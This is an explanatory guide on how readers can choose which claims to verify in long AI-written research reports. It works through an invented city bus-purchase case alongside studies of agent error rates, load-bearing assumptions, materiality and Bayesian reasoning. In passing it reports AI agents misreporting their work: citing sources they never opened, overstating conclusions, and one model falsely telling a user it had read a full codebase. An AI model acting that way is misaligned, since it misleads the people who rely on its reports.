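# Choosing which claims to spot-check in a long AI-written report

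## What is a spot-check, and why not check everything?

A spot-check means verifying some of a report's claims against outside evidence and leaving the rest unverified. Auditors and editors do this when they lack the time or money to check everything. Readers can now use the same method on the long research reports that AI systems write in minutes. A reader who wants to rely on such a report has to decide, after checking a few claims, how far to trust the others. That decision depends on how the report was produced, how many claims it contains and how often such claims are wrong.

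### How a research agent writes a report

ChatGPT Deep Research, Gemini Deep Research and Claude Research are research agents, which are systems built on language models that search the web, read, combine what they find and write it up with citations. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary prompting in that the system, rather than a person, picks the next step.

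The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes one such system in detail. Several planning agents search briefly and each propose an outline. Other agents merge the proposals, look for missing questions and settle on a plan that lists every section, what it must answer and where to start looking. One agent per section then gathers its own evidence and writes a finished section with citations. These agents work in parallel and don't rely on one another's text. The software joins the sections, an editing agent checks the whole draft for repetitions and conflicts, and further agents rewrite the passages that need it. These rewriting agents use facts already in the draft, so a figure that a section's writer copied wrongly can remain after editing. Claude Research divides the work similarly, with a lead agent, parallel search agents and, according to The Decoder's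 *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, a separate agent for citations.

Information can be lost or distorted whenever one agent passes it to another. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) sampled sentences from each agent's output in three open-source systems and compared them with the material that agent had received. Agents that summarised a single document made the fewest mistakes, in 0.9% of sampled sentences in one system and 14.9% in another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that summarised all the documents from a search together made mistakes in 62% of sampled sentences. These mistakes include correct sentences that lost their citation as well as sentences with no basis in the material. About 31% of the errors that AI-Q's top-level agent introduced into final reports were unsupported content, and the rest were citation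 errors.

An agent may cite a page it never opened. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) logged what two models opened while writing 65 reports each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). Luna worked mostly from search snippets, typically under 600 characters long. Asking the agent what it read is not a reliable check, because its answer may be wrong. In one test in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Fable 5 told its user it had read the full source code of a service, but it had opened only 41 of 100 files and reported none of the four defects the testers had planted.

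### What counts as a claim, and how many are wrong

A claim is a statement in the report that evidence could show to be true or false. The benchmark *DailyReport* (2026) uses nearly the same test, requiring the statement to be objective, specific and verifiable through factual sources. "The city runs 120 diesel buses" is a claim, unlike "the city deserves better buses". Comparisons, calculated changes and statements about causes are also claims. So are conclusions such as "electric buses cost less over their lifetime", though they take more work to check. One sentence can contain several claims.

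OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* found about seven correct claims in an ordinary ChatGPT answer when GPT-5 was in thinking mode with web browsing. Reports contain dozens. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) gave nine commercial research systems the same 100 tasks and collected 900 reports. A checking agent extracted the verifiable statements from each report, meaning those involving numbers, events, dates, places or people. It searched the web for evidence on each statement, whether or not the report had cited a source, and labelled it right, wrong or unknown.

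The reports averaged about 56 such statements, from 25 for DeepSeek to 87 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the nine systems, about 70% of statements were right, 8% were wrong, and 21% couldn't be decided from the evidence the checker found. An average report therefore had about 39 right statements, 5 wrong ones and 12 undecided ones. Roughly 4% of Manus's statements were wrong, compared with 15% of Perplexity's. The checker agreed with human experts on only 73% of a sample of 80 statements, so these percentages are approximate.

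Wang and colleagues collected their reports between August and November 2025, and the systems have changed since then. The figures for 2026 models come from narrower tasks. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four agents, running models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write 1,440 investment memos from companies' official filings. Depending on the agent, the filings contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

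*NumTrace* (2026) covers even newer models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) on numerical claims about financial filings. About 2% of the claims gave a wrong value, while 12% had errors of entity or scope, such as a correct number attached to the wrong account. In *DealsFlow* (2026), two reviewers rated 240 cited claims from 20 reports on start-ups for venture capital investors. They found 84% of the claims fully supported, but 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction.

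The 8% and 2% figures aren't comparable. Luo and colleagues gave their agents a folder of documents the researchers had chosen, with no web search, and counted a claim as wrong only if those documents contradicted it. Another 5% to 11% of claims remained unresolved. The counts of claims are also hard to compare, because Luo and colleagues extracted 48 to 63 claims from memos of about a thousand words, as many as Wang and colleagues found in reports several times as long. Today's agents probably do make fewer errors than those of 2025, but these studies can't show how many fewer they make on open questions researched across the web.

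### Eighty claims and ten checks

In an invented example, a city asks an AI system whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The system's report recommends the purchase and contains 80 claims about prices, battery life, winter range, electricity costs, subsidies and the experience of other cities. The official who must act on the report has a checking budget of ten, meaning the official can check only ten of the claims.

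If the report resembles the 2025 reports in the study by Wang and colleagues, about seven of its claims are false and another 17 are undecidable. If it resembles the investment memos, about one is false. The official can't tell from the prose which claims are false or undecidable, or even which case applies.

Checking all 80 claims would take twenty hours at fifteen minutes each, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, while the ten spot-checks would take two and a half. Some claims would take much longer, because checking them means reading a technical study and judging whether it applies. The number of sources adds to the work. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) counted 41 web addresses per query from OpenAI's research agent and 113 from Google's. An official who checked all of them would redo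 much of the research that the system was supposed to save.

A second AI system can help with the checking and is worth using if available, but readers still need to choose what to check because its verdicts also need checking. The checker in *DeepResearchEval* left a fifth of statements undecided, and human reviewers upheld 94% of the 200 contradictions they reviewed from those flagged by Luo and colleagues' automated verifier. Researchers with automated tools also limit their checks. Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences because evaluating all of them would have been intractable.

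### Existence, support and truth

Suppose the bus report says that electric buses lose 30% of their range in winter, and cites a transit agency's study. A reader can check whether the study exists, whether it supports the figure, or whether the figure is true. These are separate questions, and some take much more work to answer than others.

The easiest thing to check about a cited source is whether it exists. Rao and colleagues found that 5% to 18% of the web addresses cited by ten models and agents did not open, depending on the system. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses also had no record in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, and had probably never existed. An invented source is a serious finding, and false citations have already turned up in reports by consulting firms. But software can catch most dead links before a reader sees them. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool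 for testing links, the share that did not open fell below 1%. A working link is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond the source's existence.

Many citations don't support the claims they are attached to. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including 11 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For those 11, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported the specific claims only 39% to 77% of the time. An automated judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, didn't address it or was unclear. These failure rates are far above the 8% of statements that were wrong in *DeepResearchEval*, but they don't measure how many claims were false, because many true statements have citations that don't support them.

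A source may also support only part of a claim. The transit agency may have measured a 30% loss in one fleet in one very cold city, while the report presents the figure as true of electric buses in general. Singha Roy and colleagues use the term "smoothing" for conclusions that are stronger or broader than the cited documents warrant. They scored the main conclusions of reports from seven systems on a five-point scale. At least 22% of each system's conclusions were materially overstated on every set of questions, and for Claude Opus 5.5 the share ranged from 45% to 54%. The documents cited for a claim may each support it but also contain qualifications that the report left out, so a reader who looks only for a matching sentence will accept the overstated claim.

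Checking whether a claim is true requires evidence beyond the cited source, since the source may be wrong. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave agents fabricated files, let them consult public evidence too, and judged whether the finished reports adopted the planted falsehoods as their own conclusions. Comparing claims with their citations would reveal no problem in a report that had done so. To check the winter figure, the official would need a second study or the records of a city that runs such buses.

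A claim fails a spot-check if the checker finds that it is false or that the evidence offered does not support it, and it helps to record which. Spot-checks do not reveal what the report left out, such as the nine material issues that the reviewers in *DealsFlow* found missing from their 20 reports.

### What the checks are for

The official could use the ten checks to catch errors that would change the decision. That calls for targeted selection, which means choosing claims because they matter more or seem more likely to be wrong. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares reports from nine research systems, looks up outside evidence for claims that could affect the judgment and does not attempt an exhaustive audit. Checking ten of the 80 claims at random would miss a false battery-life figure seven times out of eight, even if the error were large enough to overturn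 the recommendation.

Estimating the error rate, the share of all 80 claims that are false or unsupported, requires random selection, where each claim has a known chance of being picked. Suppose the official checks the ten most doubtful-looking claims and four fail. That doesn't mean 40% of the report is wrong, because the official deliberately picked claims that looked likely to fail. When Luo and colleagues audited their own verifier, they used 22 records that a screen had flagged as suspicious and another 120 drawn at random from the rest. They kept the two groups separate because pooling them would overstate the error rate.

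Checks can also deter careless or false claims, but only if the writer (the model and any people directing it) expects, before writing, that any claim might be checked and that a failed check will have consequences. A consultancy can lose a client, but a model faces consequences only if somebody acts on the failed check, for instance by training the model on the result or switching to another system. Ten checks on a finished bus report deter nothing if the city never commissions another. If the city commissions one every month, an official who always verifies the purchase price and never the maintenance figures gives the writer a reason to take care only over the price.

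## Which claims does the conclusion depend on?

The official has to know which of the 80 claims the recommendation depends on in order to use the ten checks where an error would change the decision. A claim is load-bearing if its being false would change the report's conclusion or the decision based on it. To identify such claims, the official can suppose that a claim is false, or that its figure is off by a plausible amount, and ask whether the recommendation would change.

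The test refers to a plausible amount because most figures are slightly wrong. If the battery lasts 11.9 years, "12 years" is false, but that is no reason to cancel the purchase. To decide what is plausible, the official needs some knowledge of how much such figures vary. Otherwise the test requires only the report and some arithmetic, so the official can apply it before looking up any evidence.

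### The test applied to the bus report

Suppose the report recommends electric buses because they cost less than diesel ones over 12 years and can complete the city's routes in winter. An electric bus costs $320,000 more to buy, but a subsidy covers $120,000 of that, so the city pays $200,000 extra. Each bus uses $12,000 of electricity a year instead of $30,000 of diesel, and its maintenance costs $7,000 a year less. Running costs fall by $25,000 a year, or $300,000 over 12 years, so the city saves $100,000 per bus overall. These figures are invented and ignore interest and inflation. The table shows the effect of changing one claim at a time.

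| Claim in the report | Supposed error | Saving per bus | Does the recommendation change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The battery lasts 12 years | It needs a $150,000 replacement after 8 | −$50,000 | Yes |
| The city will receive the subsidy | It won't | −$20,000 | Yes |
| Maintenance costs $7,000 a year less | The difference is half that | $58,000 | No |
| Diesel costs $30,000 a year | It costs 10% less | $64,000 | No |
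| Electricity costs $12,000 a year | It costs 20% more | $71,200 | No |
| The city runs 120 diesel buses | It runs 115 | $100,000 | No |

The decision to buy depends on the claims about battery life and the subsidy. It doesn't depend on the claim about the size of the fleet, though that claim would matter if the official were deciding how many buses to order.

A claim's prominence is a poor guide to how much the conclusion depends on it. The report may give the fleet size in its first sentence and mention the subsidy once, in a note under a cost table. It may also discuss a false statement at length without relying on it. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* allowed for this in its test by leaving out planted falsehoods that a report merely quoted.

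### Assumption-Based Planning and materiality

RAND, an American research institute, developed a similar test for the US Army. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about "some characteristic of the future" that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans. An assumption counts as important if the organisation would have to act or plan very differently were it false, and as vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the planners are considering.

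Dewar and colleagues warned that they were using "important" in an unusual sense. The Army expected to fight alongside other countries' forces and had spent heavily preparing for it. But its operations would stay the same if it fought alone, so the assumption wasn't important in their sense. The assumption that the Army's long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the plan would be in serious trouble without it. They found 23 assumptions behind the plan, 15 stated and 8 unstated. They printed nine as samples and judged that only the unstated ones among those nine arguably met their definition.

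In a 2002 book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar replaced "important" with "load-bearing", meaning the assumptions "upon which the success of the plan most heavily rests". Vulnerable assumptions are those that future events are most likely to overturn. In a plan for a romantic dinner, the assumption that the guest will be available is always load-bearing, but it is vulnerable for a first date and fairly safe for a spouse's birthday.

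The method needs some adapting for AI-written reports. Dewar (2002), in *A taxonomy of assumptions*, a chapter of the same book, limits planning assumptions to judgments about the future, but many claims in the bus report concern prices and trials that already exist. For those claims, the likelihood that the claim is already wrong takes the place of vulnerability. Iley and Bil, in *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase* (2015), describe a flowchart from a separate risk-management method, Active Threat and Opportunity Management, in which users ask whether an assumption could prove false and then whether that would affect the project. A reader with 80 claims will usually save time by starting with the second question, which takes no research to answer.

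The evidence that Assumption-Based Planning improves plans comes mostly from its developers' experience, and Dewar concedes that the surprises it has prevented are hard to count. This is a reason to be cautious about the method as a whole, but much less so about the test, which only involves working out what follows if one claim changes.

Auditors apply a related idea called materiality. According to the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), accounting frameworks generally treat misstatements, including omissions, as material if, "individually or in the aggregate", they "could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of users". This definition also concerns someone's decision, but it covers omissions and combinations of errors, which testing one claim at a time can miss. The FRC also tells auditors to consider the nature and circumstances of an uncorrected misstatement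 as well as its size. For example, if the bus report gives the subsidy's application deadline as one month later than it is, that small error could cost the city $120,000 per bus.

### When is a check worth making?

Some claims that the conclusion depends on aren't worth checking. In decision theory, the value of information is the improvement a reader can expect from making a decision after a check instead of before it. A check has no value if the reader would do the same thing whatever the result.

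Suppose the official thinks there is a 10% chance that the batteries will need replacing after eight years, and has no doubts about the other claims. Without a check, the official would buy the buses and expect to save 0.9 × $100,000 − 0.1 × $50,000 = $85,000 per bus. With a reliable check, the official would buy only if the battery claim held up, and would otherwise keep the diesel buses and save nothing. The expected saving would be 0.9 × $100,000 = $90,000 per bus. The check is therefore worth $5,000 per bus, or $600,000 for 120 buses, which easily justifies a day's work.

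The same check would be useless if the law already required the city to buy electric buses and the city had only one supplier. It would also be useless if it couldn't settle the matter, for instance because the battery model is three years old and nobody has a 12-year record for it. The official might do better to check who pays under the warranty if a battery fails early. With a 12-year warranty from a solvent manufacturer, the city could buy the buses without knowing how long the batteries last. Dewar calls such precautions hedging actions and gives insurance as the classic example.

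### Chains, independent supports and shared sources

The effect of a false claim depends on what else supports the conclusion. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an application that requires both residency and employment. A mistake about residency can turn a correct rejection into an approval if the applicant has a job, but it is harmless if the applicant has no job, because the application fails anyway.

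The bus report's claim about the subsidy is a chain of this kind. The city gets the money only if the programme is still open, city fleets are eligible and enough funding remains for 120 buses. If any of these is false, the case for buying fails. If each has an independent 95% chance of being true, all three hold about 86% of the time. Once the official finds that the programme has closed, checking the other two can't change the decision. It would be better to ask the funding office directly whether it will pay for 120 buses, because a firm yes would make the separate checks unnecessary.

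The report gives two reasons to believe that the buses can complete their routes in winter. The first is a calculation: a normal range of 250 km and a winter loss of 30% leave 175 km, and the longest daily route is 160 km. The second is that the same model ran longer routes through two winters in another cold city. If the true winter loss is 40%, the range falls to 150 km, which is too short for the longest route, but the other city's experience still supports the conclusion. The calculation also still holds if the report has misdescribed that city's buses.

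Testing the claims one at a time would therefore suggest that the recommendation depends on neither support, even though it fails if both are false. To avoid this, the official can apply the test to the intermediate conclusion, "the buses can complete their routes in winter", and then look at what supports it. Checking the stronger support may be enough, but if that support proves false, the official should check the other. A 40% loss in range would not disprove the other city's experience. If both findings are accurate, the official needs to know why they differ.

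Claims that seem to support a conclusion independently may share a source. Suppose the figures for winter range, electricity use, maintenance and battery life all come from the same transit agency's study. The official can learn something about all four claims by reading how the agency made its measurements. If the agency tested three new buses for six months, the study can't show that a battery lasts 12 years, and it gives only weak evidence about maintenance. Even if the study is sound, the AI system may have copied a number incorrectly, so the official still needs to compare any figure the conclusion depends on with the original.

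Different citations can also lead back to the same study. A newspaper, a consultancy and a manufacturer's website may all repeat the agency's 30%, and the bus report may cite all three. The official has to trace the figure back to whoever measured it. Even one misleading document can lead to false conclusions in finished reports, as it did in work by Zhu and colleagues that Singha Roy and colleagues cite.

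### Why the report's summary can mislead

Reading the summary and asking the AI system what its recommendation rests on are the quickest but not reliable ways to find the claims the conclusion depends on. The bus report's summary might emphasise cheap electricity and clean air even though the cost calculation fails without the subsidy. Singha Roy and colleagues found that overstatement was more pronounced when a question asked which of two options was better and why, as the city's question does. An agent justifying a choice may leave out the conditions the choice depends on.

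Some experiments have tested whether models' answers depend on the reasons they give. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose between candidates and say what a rejected one's profile lacked, then added the missing fact to the profile and asked again. In one group of three models, the added fact changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence did. A second group of three showed no significant effect. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints named a fact that the profile already contained. The experiments used short quiz questions and small models, so they are only weak evidence about long reports from much stronger systems.

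In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge explanations of a model's behaviour by whether they predict what happens when someone changes the input. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after an investigating agent renamed two parameters. The researchers say the agent's written explanations are often compelling but, in many cases, probably partly wrong, so they rely on the measured changes instead.

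The official can apply the same principle by changing a figure and recalculating the saving. Giving the AI system the new figure and asking for a new recommendation is less informative, because the answer may vary from run to run. It also shows what affects the model's output, which may differ from what the conclusion depends on.

A model can also test which claims the conclusion depends on, but the published results are poor. Zhang and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, whether changing a piece of evidence could change a decision under a fixed rule. It was right in 60% of 207 cases, and in 68% after special training. Answering "no" every time would have scored 59%. A current frontier model would probably do much better, though they didn't test one on this task. Its list of the claims that matter would be a useful starting point for the official's own arithmetic.

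### Unstated assumptions

The conclusion can depend on a claim that isn't among the 80. In *Unstated Premises*, Burke (1985) distinguishes two kinds of unstated assumption, using the argument "This wine can't be Port. If it were, it would be sweet." A "back-up" supports a stated premise, as "Port is sweet" does here. A "gap-filler" connects the premises to the conclusion, as "This wine isn't sweet" does.

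The bus report's figure for annual savings relies on a back-up assumption, that an electric bus will cover as many kilometres a year as the diesel bus it replaces. The step from "electric buses cost less" to "the city should buy them" needs a gap-filling assumption, that the depot can supply enough power to charge them. All 80 claims in the report could be true and the recommendation would still fail if a new grid connection cost more than the $12 million the city would save on 120 buses.

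Two true claims may also fail to support a conclusion that combines them. Singha Roy and colleagues call this unsupported composition. In one of their examples, a report described three techniques for making AI models cheaper to run and concluded that the combination would prevent steep increases in delay. The cited evidence covered each technique separately but not the combination. The bus report could make the same mistake by combining a low night-time electricity price with a winter timetable that requires charging at midday.

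Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for unstated assumptions behind choices. If the bus report recommends large batteries instead of chargers along the routes, the official can ask what would have to be true for large batteries to be the better choice. Dewar also recommends showing someone else the list of load-bearing assumptions and saying that these are all the planners could think of, because a newcomer may notice an obvious omission.

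Replies to objections deserve the same attention. *Flag the load bearing premises*, a page of advice on arguing about AI safety, gives the example of someone who answers "X will go wrong" with "X will be fine because of Y and Z". Y and Z then need debating too. If the bus report dismisses worries about winter range with half a sentence about heated depots and midday charging, the official should check both claims.

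### Many small errors

In the table, none of the errors in maintenance, diesel and electricity costs changes the recommendation on its own. They reduce the saving by $42,000, $36,000 and $28,800 respectively. Together they reduce it by $106,800, which turns a gain of $100,000 per bus into a loss of $6,800. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out, but a writer that tends to overstate its conclusions may make errors that mostly favour the purchase.

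Auditors deal with this problem by setting a second, lower threshold. The IAASB's *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010), an international auditing standard, calls this threshold performance materiality. Auditors set it below materiality for the financial statements as a whole to make it suitably unlikely that "the aggregate of uncorrected and undetected misstatements" exceeds materiality for the whole. The official could similarly set a threshold of $25,000 per bus, a quarter of the predicted saving, and consider checking any claim whose plausible error exceeds it, which would include all three running costs. The official should also recalculate the saving with several unfavourable figures at once. If the recommendation still holds, there are fewer claims to check.

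## Which claims are most likely to be wrong?

The official now knows that an error about the subsidy or the battery would change the decision, but not whether the report is likely to be wrong about either. Readers usually guess from warning signs, such as a claim being surprising, containing a number, being hard to source, lacking a citation or combining several sources. AI tools can add other signs. A sign helps in choosing checks only if claims with it are wrong more often than claims without it, and the evidence for this is much better for some signs than for others.

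### Surprising claims

Suppose the bus report says that the city can still apply for the subsidy after signing the purchase contract. The official, who knows how such programmes usually work, would have put the chance of this at 5% before reading the report. If the writer gets 95% of such yes-or-no questions right, whichever answer is true, the claim has only a 50% chance of being true.

To see why, imagine 400 questions like this one, with the surprising answer true in 20 and false in 380. The writer correctly gives the surprising answer in 19 of the 20 and wrongly gives it in 19 of the 380. It therefore makes 38 surprising claims, and half of them are false. In general, if *p* is the probability the reader gave the claim beforehand and *r* is the share of such questions the writer gets right, then

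P(claim is true, given that the writer makes it) = *pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]

The term *pr* is the chance that the claim is true and the writer makes it, and the other term is the chance that the claim is false and the writer makes it anyway. With *p* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.95, both equal 0.0475. If the same writer makes a claim the reader thought was 50% likely, it is 95% likely to be true. That probability falls to 83% for a claim the reader thought was 20% likely, and to 16% for one the reader thought was 1% likely.

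The answer depends on how accurate the reader's 5% estimate is. An official who knows nothing about batteries will find many true claims about them surprising. The formula also assumes that the writer errs equally often in both directions. A model that gives the usual answer when it lacks evidence would rarely invent a surprising one. If it wrongly gave the surprising answer only 1% of the time, the claim about the subsidy would be 83% likely to be true. The error studies of 2025 and 2026 don't show which pattern is more common, because they sort claims by system, topic or type of mistake, not by what a reader expected.

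### The lottery objection

In "Of Miracles" (1748), David Hume argued that nobody should believe a report of a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the report to be false. Richard Price, who got Thomas Bayes's work on probability published, replied in 1767 that people rightly believe reports of very improbable events all the time, such as lottery results. Suppose a newspaper reports that ticket 4,827 has won a lottery with 10,000 tickets. The ticket had a one in 10,000 chance of winning, so if the newspaper is right 95% of the time, the formula above gives the report about a 0.2% chance of being true, which is absurd.

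The formula goes wrong here because it assumes only one false report is possible. A newspaper that gets the winner wrong could print any of 9,999 incorrect numbers. If each is equally likely, the chance that it prints 4,827 when another ticket won is 0.05 divided by 9,999. That is small enough to offset the low chance of ticket 4,827 winning, so the report is 95% likely to be true. The corrected formula replaces 1 − *r* with *q*, the chance that the writer would make this particular claim if it were false.

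An exact figure is therefore not suspicious merely because it is exact. If the report prices an electric bus at $742,350, nobody would have predicted that number, but the same is true of any price given to the dollar. The official should check whether the price falls in a surprising range. A price of $400,000 would be worth checking if similar buses cost $700,000 or more, since leaving out the battery or quoting a smaller bus could easily produce that error.

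A figure also deserves more suspicion when it matches a mistake that the writer could easily have made. Suppose the programme changes its subsidy most years, so the official sees only a 10% chance that it is still last year's $120,000, but the report says $120,000. If half of the writer's errors on such questions come from repeating an old figure, *q* is 2.5% and the claim is 81% likely to be true. If its errors were spread evenly across a hundred wrong amounts, *q* would be 0.05% and the claim would be more than 99% likely to be true.

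### Numbers

A number can be wrong in several ways, and most of them leave the arithmetic intact.

| Error | Example in the bus report | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miscopied | A subsidy of $120,000 becomes $210,000 | The source, or a conflict with another figure |
| Outdated | $120,000 was last year's subsidy | The current programme rules |
| Wrongly computed | A 250 km range less 30% becomes 185 km | Arithmetic |
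| Wrongly scoped | The $12,000 a year for electricity is for a shorter bus | The definitions in the source |

A reader can catch a wrongly computed figure with arithmetic alone, and a miscopied one too if the report uses the correct figure elsewhere. For example, $320,000 less $210,000 doesn't leave the $200,000 that the city is supposed to pay. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark built by planting errors in real scientific papers, includes several inconsistencies that a reader can notice without outside evidence. In one paper the abstract gives −5.1 where the body has values near −1.5, and in another a constant is 370 in one section and 360 in two others.

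Such checks take little effort, and they work on human writing. Statcheck, a program that recalculates a common measure of statistical significance from the figures printed beside it, found at least one inconsistency in about half of the psychology papers it examined. But few of the numerical errors in AI-written research seem to be arithmetic mistakes. In *FinDeepIndicator*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to find financial data online and calculate indicators from it, such as IBM's lowest ratio of liabilities to assets over three years. Most models chose the right formula more than 70% of the time, yet the best system got only about 40% of the final answers right. In 300 failed cases, 87.7% of the errors were in the data, such as a figure for the wrong period or in the wrong unit, and 2.6% were in the calculation.

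Even errors that researchers label as calculation errors may begin with a wrong input. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) re-examined the results of a contest on financial reporting. At least 11 of the 12 "calculation" errors by one joint-first entry, and at least 12 of the 13 by the other, were in cases where the calculated value followed directly from the reported one, so there was no separate calculation to get wrong. In those cases, the systems had either accepted a wrong reported value or followed the wrong procedure.

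*Beyond fabrication*, by Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed study of where wrong numbers come from. Nine AI agents had run experiments and written papers about them, and the researchers traced numbers in 18 of the papers back to the agents' result files. They found 53 numbers without proper support. Of these, 47 were real values that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper reported a standard deviation (a measure of spread) as if it were an average error, and another presented the result of a single run as the mean of three. The other six had no source in the files, but the researchers couldn't show that any of them were invented.

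If the official searches a cited study for "30%" and finds it, the claim may still be wrong, because the 30% may describe something else. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested an automated check that accepted a number if it appeared anywhere in the files, and it passed 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. *NumTrace* also suggests that finding the number is not enough, because it reports far more errors of entity or scope than wrong values.

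Prominent numbers may be more reliable than the rest. An AI judge that checked a few headline numbers per paper rated Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly as one of OpenAI's agents. A stricter program that tried to trace every number could trace 14% of those in Opus 5.5's papers and 63% of those in the OpenAI agent's. The researchers treat the idea that prominent numbers are more reliable only as a hypothesis, partly because their program often fails to trace correct numbers.

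All of these studies looked only at numbers, so they don't show that numbers are wrong more often than other claims. They do show how numbers go wrong, and they give the official good reason to check a figure's period, unit and scope before redoing the arithmetic.

### Claims that are hard to source

Some facts are easy for an agent to find, such as the current price of diesel, but others are scarce or scattered, such as what a small city paid to repair its electric buses in their eighth year. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that an agent that can't find enough evidence can fill the gap with what its model learned in training, often because the report's structure requires an entry. If the agent found repair costs for only four of the six cities in a table, the figures for the other two are suspect. They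 also describe agents that, when sources conflict, rely on one they found early or one that looked prominent.

*MagTrace* (2026) suggests how much more often claims from memory can be wrong. AI systems had to report the magnetic order of materials, meaning how the magnetism of the atoms lines up, and cite papers for it. Among citations whose abstracts could be read, the abstract contradicted the claim in 17% of cases when the system didn't search, 5% when it searched once, and 7% when it worked as a full research agent. These papers all exist, so looking them up by title would not have revealed the errors. The comparison is indirect because it is between systems that could search and one that couldn't, whereas the official has to compare claims within one report.

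*OpenBioRQ* (2026) found that when a set of models answered unsolved biomedical questions, 20.3% of their citations to clinical trial registries pointed to the wrong study, compared with 13.0% of their citations to publications. A wrong citation doesn't make the claim false. Among answers that passed the benchmark's grounding test despite such a citation, 73% also cited a study that did support them.

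The sign is therefore plausible and has some support, but the official can't detect it from the text alone and has to judge how a writer could have learned the fact. An 80-claim report on buses probably contains a few claims about things that would have been very hard to find out.

### Claims without a citation

A missing citation is the easiest sign to see, but it is also one of the easiest to misread, because the source may be cited elsewhere in the report. In *DEER*, a benchmark for expert-level reports, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that 37.5% of verifiable claims had no citation of their own. They counted a claim as verifiable only if it had a citation or the context led back to one, and they put claims with no recoverable source in a separate category. For example, a report may cite a source for the efficiency of a solar cell and explain in the next sentence how engineers achieved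 it, without repeating the citation. By having a model trace uncited claims back to earlier citations, they raised the share of verifiable claims they could check from 62.5% to about 91%.

The error rates of cited and uncited claims are hard to compare. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, using reports that OpenAI's and Google's research agents wrote in July 2025 on topics covered by academic surveys.

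| | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cited statements per report | 88 | 96 |
| Share that matched their source | 79% | 73% |
| Uncited statements per report | 39 | 50 |
| Share judged true | 96% | 92% |

Li and colleagues tested cited and uncited statements differently, so the higher scores for uncited statements don't show that they are more accurate. They compared each cited statement with its source. For each uncited statement, they asked two models with web access whether it was true and took the majority of six votes. A true statement with a poor citation would fail the first test but pass the second. Most uncited statements in these reports were probably true, but a typical report still contained between one and four false ones.

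The same problem affects the low rates of support in *Cited but Not Verified*, where cited pages backed only 24% of one open-source model's claims. When a citation came at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. Models often do cite this way, but the rule must have produced some failures on sentences the citation was never meant to cover.

When a claim has no citation, it is sensible for the official to look back a few sentences for a source. If there is one, the claim is no more suspicious than the claims around it. If nothing earlier in the report supports it, the claim belongs to the group that Han and colleagues set aside, and the official will have to do a new search to check it.

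### Claims that combine several sources

A claim that draws on several documents is more likely to be wrong, because the writer has to keep the findings apart and then join them correctly. The evidence for this is fairly strong. Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from MS-Agent, a system in which one agent summarises single documents and another writes chapters from notes on many documents. They found mistakes in 0.9% of the sampled summary sentences and 61.6% of the sampled chapter sentences, although the chapter-writing agent ran on a more capable model. About four-fifths of the mistakes in the chapters were statements that the notes didn't support, and the rest concerned citations. Writing a chapter differs from summarising a page in other ways too, so the number of sources can't explain the whole gap.

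Hirsch and colleagues also changed what the main agent in Nvidia's AI-Q received, replacing notes that merged several documents with extracts from single documents. The share of citations that supported their sentences rose from 88% to 94%, and report quality stayed about the same.

More searching may leave more claims unsupported by their sources. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited pages supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suggest that the models confuse facts from different sources as they gather more material. A longer search may also lead a model to attempt more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

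In the bus report, the comparisons and totals show this sign. The $7,000 maintenance saving may come from comparing one study of electric buses with another of diesel buses, and the two may cover different repairs.

### Confidence, repeated answers and automatic checkers

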